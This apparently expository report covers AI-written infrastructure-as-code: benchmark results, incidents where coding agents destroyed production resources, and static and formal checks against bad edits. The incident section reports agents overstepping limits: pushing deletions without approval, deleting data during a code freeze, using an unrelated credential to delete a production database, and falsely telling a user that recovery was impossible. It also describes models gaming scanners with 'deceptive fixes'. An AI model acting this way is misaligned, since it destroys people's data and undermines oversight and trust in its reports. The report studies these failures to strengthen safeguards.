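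Kubecurity gets some of its results by removing invalid sections and filling in missing required fields with default values. That makes a file valid but can change what it does. If Kubecurity removed the shop's misspelled "replcas: 5" as invalid, the file would pass, and Kubernetes would run one copy instead of five. Kubernetes' command-line tool rejects the file, so the engineer at least learns of the mistake.

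The scanners can't detect whether a value suits the program either, as with the memory limits in Zhang and colleagues' study. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired program can pass their checks and still behave differently than before.

### Working out what an engineer meant to change

A model may also have to update the files after an engineer has changed the live system by hand. Yang and colleagues tested NSync, which uses the cloud provider's logs to make such updates, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model. The test covered 372 artificial changes to five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources. An update counted as correct if Terraform found nothing to change when it compared the new files with the live system.

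NSync got at least one of three attempts right in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an agent that used the same model with only general tools. On a single attempt, the scores were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt scores are closer to what a company could expect, because a company would not have the correct answer that let the researchers tell which of the three attempts had worked.

Terraform's long plans filled the general agent's working memory, and it sometimes wrongly concluded that applying the existing files would solve the problem. That would have made the live system match the files, but by undoing the engineer's change. If the change had been an emergency repair, undoing it would have brought back the fault.

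NSync first has the model summarize the purpose of the logged changes. When the researchers left out this step on one of the projects, NSync's accuracy stayed at 98%, though it used more computation. The summary seems to help the model find what changed rather than why someone changed it. If an engineer switched on extra logging while debugging, the provider's log would show the change but might not show that the engineer meant to switch it off the next day. The test treated every change as one to keep, so an update that made the temporary logging permanent would have counted as correct.

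### Newer models and the missing human comparison

Some of these results are out of date. GPT-4's 19% on IaC-Eval is far below what later models achieve with documentation or tools. GPT-4o's invented settings are also a poor guide to current practice, since an agent can now look up the documentation and run Terraform's checks before it proposes a file. The most recent of these tests appeared in September 2026, so none covers models released since.

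Newer models don't improve every score equally, though. In Ghorab and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 corrected 44% of faults and GPT-3.5 corrected 14% when each had only the file. Naming the type of fault in the prompt raised those rates to 90% and 88%, so this information helped more than using the newer model did.

A quarter of GPT-4o's valid files did not meet the request, and this is the result that most needs retesting. It could be retested with the version of IaC-Eval in *Verifier-First Evaluation*, which is updated for current Terraform and counts failed checks, failed plans and failed intent tests separately. The problem may persist, since Claude Opus 4.8 often left out required behavior when it wrote program specifications in a study by Ma and colleagues.

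None of the writing, editing and repair experiments whose scores appear here had engineers do the same tasks under the same conditions. They show that models make mistakes, but not whether they make more than people would. *Compared to What?* (2026) addresses this problem for security by running the same scanners on human-written and AI-written files. Without such a baseline, a high number of warnings could mean that models make many security mistakes, that they put more infrastructure in each file, or that the scanner flags almost everything.

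The evidence on how well people write configuration that matches intent is only incidental. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran IaC-Eval's reference solutions, only 59% produced a working plan. Some used outdated settings or relied on missing files, so the figure partly reflects how quickly Terraform files age. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable releases of 73 Kubernetes projects and found that maintainers had corrected 72 of 336 faults and added 21 new ones. But nobody had asked the maintainers to correct those faults, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 90%.

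A fair comparison would also need realistic requests. *Specification-Driven DevOps* points out that benchmarks usually give the model a request that an expert has already specified in detail. The model that reduced the shop's payment service to one copy had been told only to cut costs. An engineer given the same instruction might have known about the holiday sale or asked for more information.

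## Incidents in which AI-written changes reached live systems

Several people have published accounts of AI agents making mistakes on systems that customers were using. The most detailed account involving a specification comes from Blended Labs, whose engineer recovered production in about 11 minutes. In most of the others, the agent ran a destructive command directly, so the accounts allow a rough comparison between agents that write specifications and agents that run commands themselves.

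### The deletion of 29 June 2026

An engineer was using a coding agent to fix faults in a Kubernetes cluster. For an hour the agent had found real problems and suggested sensible fixes, and the engineer had kept approving them in a rhythm the engineer later called "blinding".

While investigating a service that kept failing to deploy, the agent noticed that two blocks in different files, unrelated to the failure, defined the same object under the same name. It called one a duplicate, said it would remove it, and pushed the commit before the engineer could press Escape. The engineer typed an objection, but Flux had already fetched the commit and applied it.

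The block defined "flux-system", the root configuration that points Flux to everything else it manages, including production, staging and monitoring. Because pruning was on, Flux deleted the root object from the cluster. When the engineer listed the services, only one of about a dozen appeared.

It isn't clear how much stopped. The engineer writes in one place that the cluster deleted everything, and in another that the services were "frozen", meaning that no tool could manage them. Services that keep running unmanaged are a much smaller problem than services that have stopped, and the engineer doesn't describe what customers experienced.

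The repository's history shows the faulty commit at 12:15 and the commit that restored the block at 12:19. Flux would normally have fetched the restored version by itself, but it had deleted its own configuration, so the engineer had to apply the file by hand. Services resumed within about two minutes of the fix. If recovery took 11 minutes from when the engineer noticed, it ended no earlier than about 12:26, seven minutes after the corrected file was committed. The manual step probably explains part of that delay.

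People make the same mistake. The engineer recognized the failure at once, having caused it before, and another participant in the chat about Ory's outage admitted to recently setting off a similar chain of deletions with Flux. Two blocks with the same name look redundant to anyone who doesn't know why both are there. The agent contributed mainly by working fast and by making good suggestions for an hour, which had left the engineer less watchful.

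The agent's permissions mattered more than its reasoning. It could open pull requests, but it could also push directly to the branch that Flux followed. HelixML does not give its agents that second permission. Under that rule, the engineer's objection would have come in time to stop the change. A less attentive reviewer might still have approved it, because the commit's title described the removal of a duplicate as a fix, and the same commit added a harmless-looking timeout to another component.

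### Two readings of the recovery

The engineer credits GitOps with the quick recovery. The history showed which commit caused the damage and what the files had contained before it, and the repair took three commands. The engineer estimates that the repair would have taken hours without GitOps.

But GitOps is also why an edit to a text file caused an outage. If the company had applied the same files by hand, deleting the block would have changed nothing until somebody ran the tool. With pruning off, Flux would have left the root object in place. On this reading, the 11 minutes measure how quickly people could repair damage that the reconciler had spread.

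Both readings are correct, but they compare the incident with different alternatives. Automatic reconciliation made the outcome worse than it would have been if no system automatically applied changes from the repository. But if an agent had deleted the same object by command in a company with no repository, the engineer would have had no commit to revert.

Flux can restore deleted resources when the repository is intact, as an incident without AI shows. In *My Script Deleted Staging* (2026), an engineer ran a clean-up script meant for a test cluster. The script lacked the line that selected the cluster, so it ran against staging, the cluster the engineer had used last. It deleted Flux objects and other managed resources directly from the cluster. Flux recreated them from the repository within about ten minutes. The team learned of the deletion on Monday morning from the audit logs.

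Flux therefore repairs damage to the live system when the files are correct, but it also applies any errors in the files to that system. When an agent edits files instead of running commands, Flux spreads its mistakes rather than repairing them. This is the most concrete form of the relocation argument, and it is a good reason to require approval before an agent's commit reaches the branch that Flux follows.

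Flux can restore only what the repository contains. HelixML also uses Flux, yet its employee had to rebuild the deleted build system by hand. HelixML doesn't explain why, but the messages were full of passwords and keys, which suggests that the repository lacked at least those.

### Agents that ran destructive commands

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. His team hadn't realized that development and production shared one database. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

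The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit later separated development databases from production ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes a slower accident on 26 February 2026. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform. Against the agent's advice, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran his online course platform, to save $5 to $10 a month. He had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that record, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to create it again.

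Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, then said that "terraform destroy" would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. But the old state file listed the real platform, so Terraform destroyed that, including the database and its automatic backups.

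This was direct execution, even though Terraform is a desired-state tool. The agent ran a command that removes everything the state file lists, with the usual confirmation prompt switched off. Nobody had edited the description of the platform.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a mismatched credential during a routine job in the staging environment. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the second credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything.

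In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab confirms the deletion but disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit a credential. He lists narrower kinds of credential that the company could have used, though he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried out the deletion immediately.

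Amazon disputes the best-known case, which The Decoder summarizes from a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. According to the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A service that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the event was brief, led to no customer inquiries, and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving a different Amazon tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

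Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December interruption are closer than the argument over them suggests. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that engineers allowed it to act. A role is an access policy, so if Amazon is right, a faulty specification, presumably one that granted too much access, let the agent do the damage directly. Amazon has since made a colleague's review mandatory for access to production.

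| Incident | Warning | Record | Recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Labs, a commit that Flux applied | The agent announced the removal just before pushing it | A commit with the exact change | A revert and a manual step, in about 11 minutes | Control of most services; no mention of lost data |
| Replit, database commands | A freeze was in force, but nobody describes any notice of the deletion | The conversation with the agent, which included false information about recovery | Lemkin rolled the data back | About 2,400 records, later recovered |
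| Grigorev, "terraform destroy" | About an hour, starting with the odd list of new resources | The agent's messages and Amazon's record of the request | Amazon found and restored a hidden backup after 24 hours | The platform, for about a day |
| PocketOS, a deletion request | None | The request itself | Railway restored the data after two days | Three months of bookings, until the recovery |
| Kiro, changes to a live system | Not public | An internal Amazon review | Not public | One service in one region, for 13 hours according to the Financial Times |

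The table doesn't show that authoring always gives people more warning. Blended Labs' engineer had seconds of warning, while Grigorev had an hour but misread what he saw. If approval had been required, the engineer would have had as much time as the review took. Direct commands can also wait for approval, as Terraform's do unless someone turns the prompt off.

### Why a revert doesn't bring back data

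Blended Labs recovered much faster than Grigorev or PocketOS, but the difference is weak evidence for or against GitOps because the agents had destroyed different things. At Blended Labs, Flux deleted configuration that the repository contained in full, while Grigorev and PocketOS lost databases.

HelixML's repository, for example, records only the size of the build system's disk. The disk held about 7 gigabytes of data that programs had written while running, none of which was ever in the repository. If someone deleted the disk and its entry in the repository, reverting the commit that removed the entry would create an empty disk.

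While Amazon's staff looked for Grigorev's data, he rebuilt other parts of the platform fairly quickly from the Terraform files. He could also create a new database, but it was empty. The old contents, including more than 1.9 million rows of course answers, came back only when Amazon restored the backup.

Backups can disappear along with the data. Terraform's deletion request to Amazon covered the database and all its snapshots, so Grigorev could see no backups and paid for a higher level of support to get help quickly. At PocketOS, the deletion also made the volume's regular backups unavailable, and the company had to work from a three-month-old copy until Railway restored from a separate disaster backup. An agent that edits only files could cause a similar loss if one entry in the specification controlled both a database and its backups.

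The companies have since added protections that don't depend on a revert. Grigorev keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one every night to test that it works. Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours. Replit saves the development database's contents in its checkpoints along with the project's files, so one rollback can restore both. Customers can restore a production database to an earlier point in time, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page.

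When only configuration was lost, recovery took about ten minutes, whether a script had deleted it directly or an agent had removed it from the files. Recovery time seems to depend more on what is deleted than on how it is deleted.

The arrangement still limits what an agent can delete. Specifications don't normally list individual customer records, so an agent that could only edit infrastructure files could not have run the commands that emptied Lemkin's database. But it could remove the entry for a whole database, and with pruning on, the reconciler might delete the database and everything in it.

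### What large providers have reported

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare do not appear to have published any report that attributes an outage to AI-written configuration. The closest case concerns Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss them.

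Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool neither ran the command nor wrote the change, so a log of changes would presumably show only the engineer's name, and even a company that wanted to count such incidents would find it hard.

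Other reports don't make clear who wrote the change. OpenAI (2026) blames an "incompatible configuration update" for two interruptions to ChatGPT and other services on 25 July 2026, but its summary doesn't identify the update's author.

AI also seems to cause outages indirectly. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the official causes of several failures in November 2026. Microsoft blamed two software bugs for an email outage of nearly a day, and a router fault disrupted US air traffic. But Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, also pointed to companies patching many more security flaws than before. AI models had found thousands of these flaws, and administrators were hurrying to fix them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of the patches caused system failures. In the loss formula, AI can therefore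 raise N, the number of changes, and probably p, the chance that each is wrong, even when people write every change.

### Who publishes these accounts

Most of the detailed accounts were published by choice, often by people with a stake in how readers would interpret them. Crane was angry with Railway, had contacted lawyers, and invited reporters to write to him. He also published before Railway had recovered his data, so his description of the loss was out of date within days. Amazon, by contrast, has an interest in showing that its AI tools were not at fault.

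The agents' explanations of their own behavior are even weaker evidence. Crane publishes what he calls a confession, in which the agent lists the rules it broke, and SaaStr repeats that Replit's agent "panicked". A model generates such text afterward, in answer to a leading question. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, and its account of its motives deserves no more trust than that claim.

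Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these stories, because they don't include how many changes the agents made safely. Sudden deletions are also more likely to become public stories than intent errors that do no visible harm at first, so the shortage of stories about intent errors doesn't show that they are rare.

Publicity may also affect how an incident ends. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked on Railway's support forum whether any copy survived. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of his own loss and got his data back two days later.

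## What static checks can prove about a specification before it is applied

The engineer at Blended Labs had seconds to stop the agent's commit before Flux applied it. A static check can finish in that time, and it applies the same rules after an hour of sensible suggestions as at the start. Static checks differ in how much of a file's meaning they cover. The simplest compare the file with a list of permitted fields, while the most powerful prove a statement about every request an access policy could receive.

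Four bad edits to the shop's files show the difference: misspelling "replicas: 5" as "replcas: 5", setting "replicas: 1" to cut costs, adding a stray hyphen that opens the database to more programs, and deleting database-access.yaml.

### Checking the format

Validators such as "terraform validate" for Terraform and kubeconform for Kubernetes check a file against its schema, which defines the fields it may or must contain. They reject the misspelled field "replcas". The other three edits pass because the new number of copies is valid, the network policy is well-formed with or without the hyphen, and a deleted file leaves nothing to validate.

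Format checks can still prevent serious outages. A schema that required a value in every field of Google's quota policies might have rejected the blank fields that took down Google Cloud in June 2025.

*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes a large gap in Terraform's own validation. Terraform's core program is the same for every cloud, and each provider adds rules through a plug-in, but these rules can cover only one setting at a time. A plug-in can require a machine's priority to be "Regular" or "Spot", but it can't require a machine and its network card to be in the same region. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a deployment with mismatched regions fails, but only after Terraform has started building it.

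To measure the gap, the researchers generated about 500 Azure configurations that break such rules. Terraform's validation flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems. It found deployment-breaking mistakes in only 4% of the configurations.

### Scanning for known bad patterns

A scanner like Checkov, which Chauhan used to score AI repairs, searches files for patterns that experts consider dangerous, such as a remote-login port open to the whole internet. A company can use one without writing its own rules. *Compared to What?* applied schema validators first and then three scanners. It warns that scanner output becomes less reliable, without warning, when a file can't be parsed, so a clean report may mean only that the scanner couldn't read the file.

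A check that matches patterns does not work out what a file does. According to *TerraProbe* (2026), a Checkov rule may detect a wildcard that grants access to every resource when it appears in one position in a file, but miss the same wildcard in the next position. A model that edits a file until the alert disappears may therefore have moved the problem to a place the rule doesn't cover, which *TerraProbe* calls a deceptive fix.

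Scanners also flag harmless files. *IntelliSA* (2026) describes security engineers overwhelmed by false alarms and adds a learned filter that removes alerts which don't fit their context. People had labeled the real problems in 241 scripts for three older configuration tools. The filtered scanner beat the alternatives, with F1 scores of 85%, 88% and 77%. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real problems found, and reaches 100% only if both do.)

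A high number of alerts can also be misleading because the alerts may be unrelated to deployment failures. Checkov flagged 66% of Qiu and colleagues' faulty configurations, although it isn't designed to predict such failures. Many of the original files were insecure, and the researchers had removed parts that didn't affect deployment, such as firewall rules, which Checkov then reported as missing.

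A scanner can flag the shop's "replicas: 1" only if its rules include a minimum number of copies. It would probably miss the hyphen, because both versions of the policy have sensible-looking restrictions. A scanner that reads one file at a time can't report a deleted file, though one that reads the whole repository could check that every database has a policy. In Zhang and colleagues' test, eight such tools together found fewer than one in ten known Kubernetes defects.

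### Enforcing a company's own rules at the cluster

A company can also write its own validation rules and enforce them at the API server. Every change to the cluster passes through that server, so the rules apply to changes made by the reconciler, engineers and any agent with direct access. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine, and Kyverno, which is built for Kubernetes, can both enforce these rules. Kubernetes also has a built-in mechanism, which became stable in version 1.30.

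The example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* limits a program to five copies. The shop needs a minimum instead. Its rule would apply whenever anyone creates or updates a Deployment, the kind of object that payments.yaml describes, and would require this condition to be true:

```
object.spec.replicas >= 2
```

Under this rule, the API server rejects "replicas: 1" and the three existing copies keep running. None of the simpler checks would reliably stop that edit.

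The rule has no effect until someone adds a "binding", a second object that specifies where the rule applies and what happens when a file breaks it. The API server can deny the request, return a warning or record the problem in an audit log. A warning goes to the sender of the request, which under GitOps is the reconciler, so a person may never read it. A rule can also take its minimum from a separate object, and the binding must then specify what happens if that object is missing. One of the two options is to let the request through.

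The shop's rule covers only creation and updates, so it doesn't apply when the reconciler prunes something. Extending it to deletions also requires changing it to refer to the old object, because a deletion request has no new object to examine.

Kyverno's *All Policies* includes a sample rule that blocks updates and deletions of any network service labeled "protected", unless the request comes from an account with the cluster-admin role, which gives full control. The shop could write a similar rule for its network policies. But if its reconciler runs as cluster-admin, the exception would allow the pruning.

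Giant Swarm, a company that manages Kubernetes clusters, had trouble with bulk deletions caused by a bug in an old version of one of its command-line tools. Its *Restricting cluster-admin permissions* explains that the ordinary permission system could not subtract one action from a role that allows everything, so the company then used Kyverno to block bulk deletion for everybody. A ban like this also blocks deletions that people want, until someone changes it.

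### Learning rules from other people's files

Writing rules by hand is slow, and cloud providers don't document everything their systems require. Qiu and colleagues therefore built Zodiac, which infers rules from public Terraform files for Azure and then tests those rules on the real cloud.

Zodiac started with 26,000 repositories, which yielded about 6,000 usable projects. It looked for patterns that fit a set of templates, such as "if a machine connects to a network card, both are in the same region". GPT-4 filled in some missing details, such as how many disks a type of machine can have. This produced about 9,800 candidate rules in under two hours, and statistical filters removed more than half.

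For each remaining rule, Zodiac then took a real configuration that followed the rule and changed as little as possible to break the rule. If the original deployed and the altered copy failed, Zodiac accepted the rule. The tests took up to three days and cost less than a dollar each. They confirmed 539 rules, but 29 (5.4%) turned out to be wrong, leaving 510 rules for 52 resource types.

Some of the rules would surprise an experienced engineer. An Azure machine's system disk and data disk can't have the same name, even though Terraform treats them as unrelated. A "Premium" storage account can't use one of the stronger forms of backup across regions, which the cheaper "Standard" account offers. The rules exposed mistakes in 85 (2.0%) of the projects used for testing and in four examples in the official documentation for Terraform's Azure plug-in, which the developers then fixed.

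The 29 wrong rules show the limits of learning from common practice. One required certain machines to specify a source image. Azure also lets customers attach an existing disk, which needs no image, but so few people do this that Zodiac found no examples. The researchers used further tests and the documentation to remove the wrong rules, but they don't guarantee that the remaining rules are all correct. Zodiac also doesn't cover regional differences or account quotas.

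Zodiac's rules would catch many AI-written files that fail to deploy, but they can't catch intent errors, because Zodiac rejects a candidate rule whenever the file that breaks it deploys successfully. If every payment service on the internet ran at least two copies, Zodiac would generate that minimum as a candidate rule, then discard it after a test configuration with one copy deployed.

### Turning an access policy into a formula

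Logical analysis covers what a policy does, however it is written. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for this analysis. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Their example concerns the files for a university course. Someone has replaced an old access policy with a shorter one:

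```
old policy
  allow  students     to read  cs240/Exam.pdf
  allow  assistants   to read  cs240/Exam.pdf and cs240/Answer.pdf

new policy
  allow  everyone     to read  cs240/*
  deny   students     to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The new policy looks reasonable at first. Students can read the exam but not the answers, and assistants can read both.

Amazon grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. The order of the statements doesn't matter. A request has three parts that count here: the person making it (p), the action (a) and the file (r). Each policy therefore becomes a formula that is true for the requests it allows:

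```
old  =  a = read  and
        ( (p = students   and  r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
          or
          (p = assistants and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf)) )

new  =  a = read  and  r begins with "cs240/"
        and not (p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

To check whether the new policy grants anything extra, the solver searches for a request that makes "new and not old" true. It can divide the possible requests into cases rather than try each one, which would be impossible because there are endlessly many possible names and files.

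If p is students, the new policy denies access to the answers, and the old policy already allowed access to the exam. The change lets students read every other file in cs240, such as cs240/ClassRoster.pdf. Assistants can now read those files too. If p is anyone else, the old policy allows nothing, and the new one allows every file in the folder.

| Request to read | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
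| A student, Exam.pdf | Allowed | Allowed |
| A student, ClassRoster.pdf | Denied | Allowed |
| A stranger, Answer.pdf | Denied | Allowed |

The last two rows show that the new policy grants extra access. The final row is the most serious because anyone on the internet can read the exam answers. The "deny" statement applies only to users Amazon identifies as students, so a student could presumably get the answers without signing in.

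Swapping the formulas checks whether anyone has lost access. "Old and not new" can be satisfied only by a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies. The old policy allows only three combinations: students with the exam, assistants with the exam, and assistants with the answers. The new policy allows all three, so the solver proves that no such request exists. The new policy is strictly more permissive than the old one.

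A pattern scanner might have caught this mistake too, since "everyone" is an obvious word to search for. Backes and colleagues give another example that is harder to catch this way. A message queue accepts messages from anyone, on condition that they come from one named source. Someone adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which now checks the source only if a message has one. A message with no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly reports that the queue is open to the world, even though the trusted source still appears in the file.

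The same method exposes the shop's stray hyphen. Zelkova handles Amazon's access policies rather than Kubernetes network policies, but the formulas are just as short:

```
before  =  namespace = shop  and  label = payments
after   =  namespace = shop  or
           (namespace = the database's own  and  label = payments)
```

A solver searching for connections allowed after the change but not before it would find, for instance, one from a program labeled "reports" in the shop team's namespace. A reviewer who might overlook a hyphen can easily judge whether the reporting program should connect to the payment database. The comparison would also catch the deleted file if it covered all the policies together, because every connection to the database is allowed when no policy selects it.

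*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and concludes that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for access policies. Amazon's figures give this view some support. Its engineers wrote a special solver for complicated text patterns, but among a million randomly chosen questions for which a matching request existed, that solver was the fastest in only 525. Backes and colleagues agree that such cases are rare, but Amazon gets millions of questions a day. A company with a few hundred simple policies may do well enough without proofs.

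### What a proof covers and what the model leaves out

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* defines an analysis as sound if every property it confirms holds in all possible scenarios, and complete if every violation it reports can really happen. Pattern scanners guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. Zelkova's creators claim that it is sound, and it returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle. A company must then either block a change that may be fine or accept one that nobody has checked.

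Both guarantees apply to a model of the cloud, and the model can leave out something important. Zelkova examines one policy at a time, but Amazon often combines several. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a user role called Ace in one account that asks to read a photo stored in another account:

| The photo store's policy | Ace's own policy | Result |
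|---|---|---|
| Allows Ace's account | Allows nothing | Denied |
| Allows nothing | Allows reading the photo | Denied |
| Allows Ace's account | Allows reading the photo | Allowed |

In the last row, the photo store grants access to the whole account, and the account passes it on to Ace. The store's policy doesn't mention Ace, so analyzed alone, it doesn't allow Ace in. A tool that checked the policies separately and combined the results would therefore miss Ace's access.

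Barnett and colleagues built a second tool that models these combinations. To check its accuracy, they ran about 1,500 test cases through the model and through Amazon's real authorization program, and the results matched every time. They also wrote a program that followed Amazon's public documentation, and it missed two unusual cases. Before Amazon corrected the documentation, an engineer or AI model that had learned the rules from it could have been wrong about those cases.

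An incomplete model can also cause false alarms. Cedar, a language that Amazon designed for permissions inside applications, lets teams belong to other teams. According to *Cedar* (2024), the basic translation into formulas allowed team A to belong to team B while B belonged to A. Real team structures can't contain such a loop, so a solver could report a violation that would never happen. The designers added the missing constraints and proved that their translation is sound and complete, which was possible because they had deliberately kept the language simple.

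The Cedar designers' proofs are about a mathematical model of Cedar, but customers run a separate program written in another language. The designers compare the two by giving both the same random inputs, and have found nearly two dozen bugs this way.

Networks are harder to model because their equipment comes from many manufacturers. Batfish reads the configuration of every router, calculates where the network would send each kind of traffic, and checks the result against the engineers' requirements. In *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report that most of Batfish's modeling errors came from behavior that manufacturers hadn't documented. For instance, a configuration may tell a router to filter incoming routes with a list that nobody has defined, and the manual doesn't explain what the router will do. The team now tests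 such cases in an emulator. They found that Batfish was useful even with an imperfect model, because many serious configuration mistakes don't depend on the details it gets wrong.

Some facts are outside all these models. Zelkova can prove that only assistants can read a file, but not that the file contains the right exam or that an assistant hasn't shared a password. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software supports it. In a cluster without that support, a proof about the shop's database-access.yaml would still be correct, but the policy wouldn't block any traffic.

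### Why the computing scales and the list of properties doesn't

Access policies with wildcards are extremely hard to analyze in the worst case, but real policies are usually easy. In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues' tool, which handles combinations of policies, had a median response time of 182 milliseconds and handled 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds. Amazon's services were sending it about two million requests a week. Batfish can analyze networks with thousands of devices in minutes. Its developers achieved this by replacing general-purpose logic tools with methods designed for networks, which calculate traffic paths about a thousand times faster.

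At 160 milliseconds per change, a solver would need less than three minutes of computing time to check 1,000 changes a month. If AI multiplies N, the number of changes, by ten, the checks would still take less than half an hour a month. But a solver checks only what people specify, so they have to know what is important to check.

Amazon offers its customers ready-made checks, such as whether a policy makes data public. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. Amazon wanted customers to be able to switch the check on with one click, so the definition couldn't depend on information about each company. D'Antoni and colleagues write that the check treats the accounts, networks and users named in the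 policy as trusted and looks for access beyond them. If a model names the wrong partner company's account, the policy probably won't count as public, because the check has no information about which partner the customer meant.

An organization can add its own limits. In Backes and colleagues' example, the university decides that people may read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes this limit as an ordinary access policy, and Zelkova checks that no other policy allows more. Somebody has to think of the limit first, but once it is written, it applies to every later change, whether a person or a model writes the change.

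The limits have to rule out too little access as well as too much. A policy that admits nobody passes every test for excessive access, and a model told to clear a security alert might write such a policy. One of Amazon's internal tools therefore runs two checks on changes to company-wide policies, one for new access that should never exist and one for the loss of access that applications need. The second check requires someone to keep an up-to-date list of what each application needs.

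Requirements that seem obvious can be hard to state. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" could mean that every machine in A must reach every machine in B, that one machine in A must reach all of B, or several other things. After an engineer chooses a meaning, Batfish may still report violations that nobody cares about, such as the network correctly dropping traffic with a forged address, and a long list of these can hide a real fault. Xu (2024), in *High-Quality Network Specifications via Coverage Analysis and Relational Abstractions*, finds that engineers struggle to specify completely and precisely what a network should do, because modern networks are large and change quickly.

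Comparing a new policy with the previous one avoids much of this work, since the old version serves as the standard. But the result is "more permissive" whether the change is a dangerous mistake or gives a new colleague the access they need, so a person still has to decide which it is. A company that makes 1,000 changes a month might need three minutes of computing to run the comparisons and many hours for people to make those decisions.

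The exception is an edit that isn't supposed to change anything. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing app whose developers split one long policy into three shorter ones. The original let people view their own photos and any public images. The new version blocked access to private files in a separate statement, so owners could no longer see their own private photos. The analysis reported that the new version was less permissive. Because the developers wanted only to tidy up the policy, any result except "equivalent" meant a mistake.

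A similar comparison might have prevented two of the worst deletions. People at Skyscanner described the edit that removed 478 services as having no effect, and the agent at Blended Labs thought it was removing a duplicate. In both cases, a program could have generated the full configuration before and after the edit and blocked the change because they differed. This works only if whoever proposes such an edit has to declare that it should change nothing.

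The checks themselves can contain mistakes. According to *ControlsDSL*, cloud providers usually write their compliance rules as ordinary programs, which are hard to test thoroughly. The paper, from Amazon, proposes a more limited language so that a solver can generate test cases for a rule or prove that two versions of it are equivalent. That would show whether a rule works as written, but not whether the company has all the rules it needs.

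For the shop's four bad edits, the checks that work depend on increasingly specific information from people:

| Edit | What it gets past | What can stop it | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "replcas: 5" | Nothing, if validation is strict | Schema validation | Nothing beyond the schema that comes with Kubernetes |
| "replicas: 1" | Schema validation, most scanners, mined rules and access analysis | A validation rule at the API server | The minimum number of copies |
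| The stray hyphen | Schema validation, most scanners and mined rules | A logical comparison of the old and new policies | A decision on whether the new connections are wanted |
| Deleting database-access.yaml | Any check that reads only the files that remain, one at a time | A rule against deletion, or a comparison of all the policies together | A list of objects to protect, or the same decision about connections |

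Suppose the shop adopts all of these checks. A week before the holiday sale, a model assigned to cut costs writes "replicas: 2" based on current traffic. The file passes every check because it is well-formed, meets the minimum, deploys without errors and changes nobody's access. But the shop needs five replicas for the sale, and the sale date is in the marketing team's calendar, which the checks don't read.

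## What happens when AI also writes the policies and validation rules

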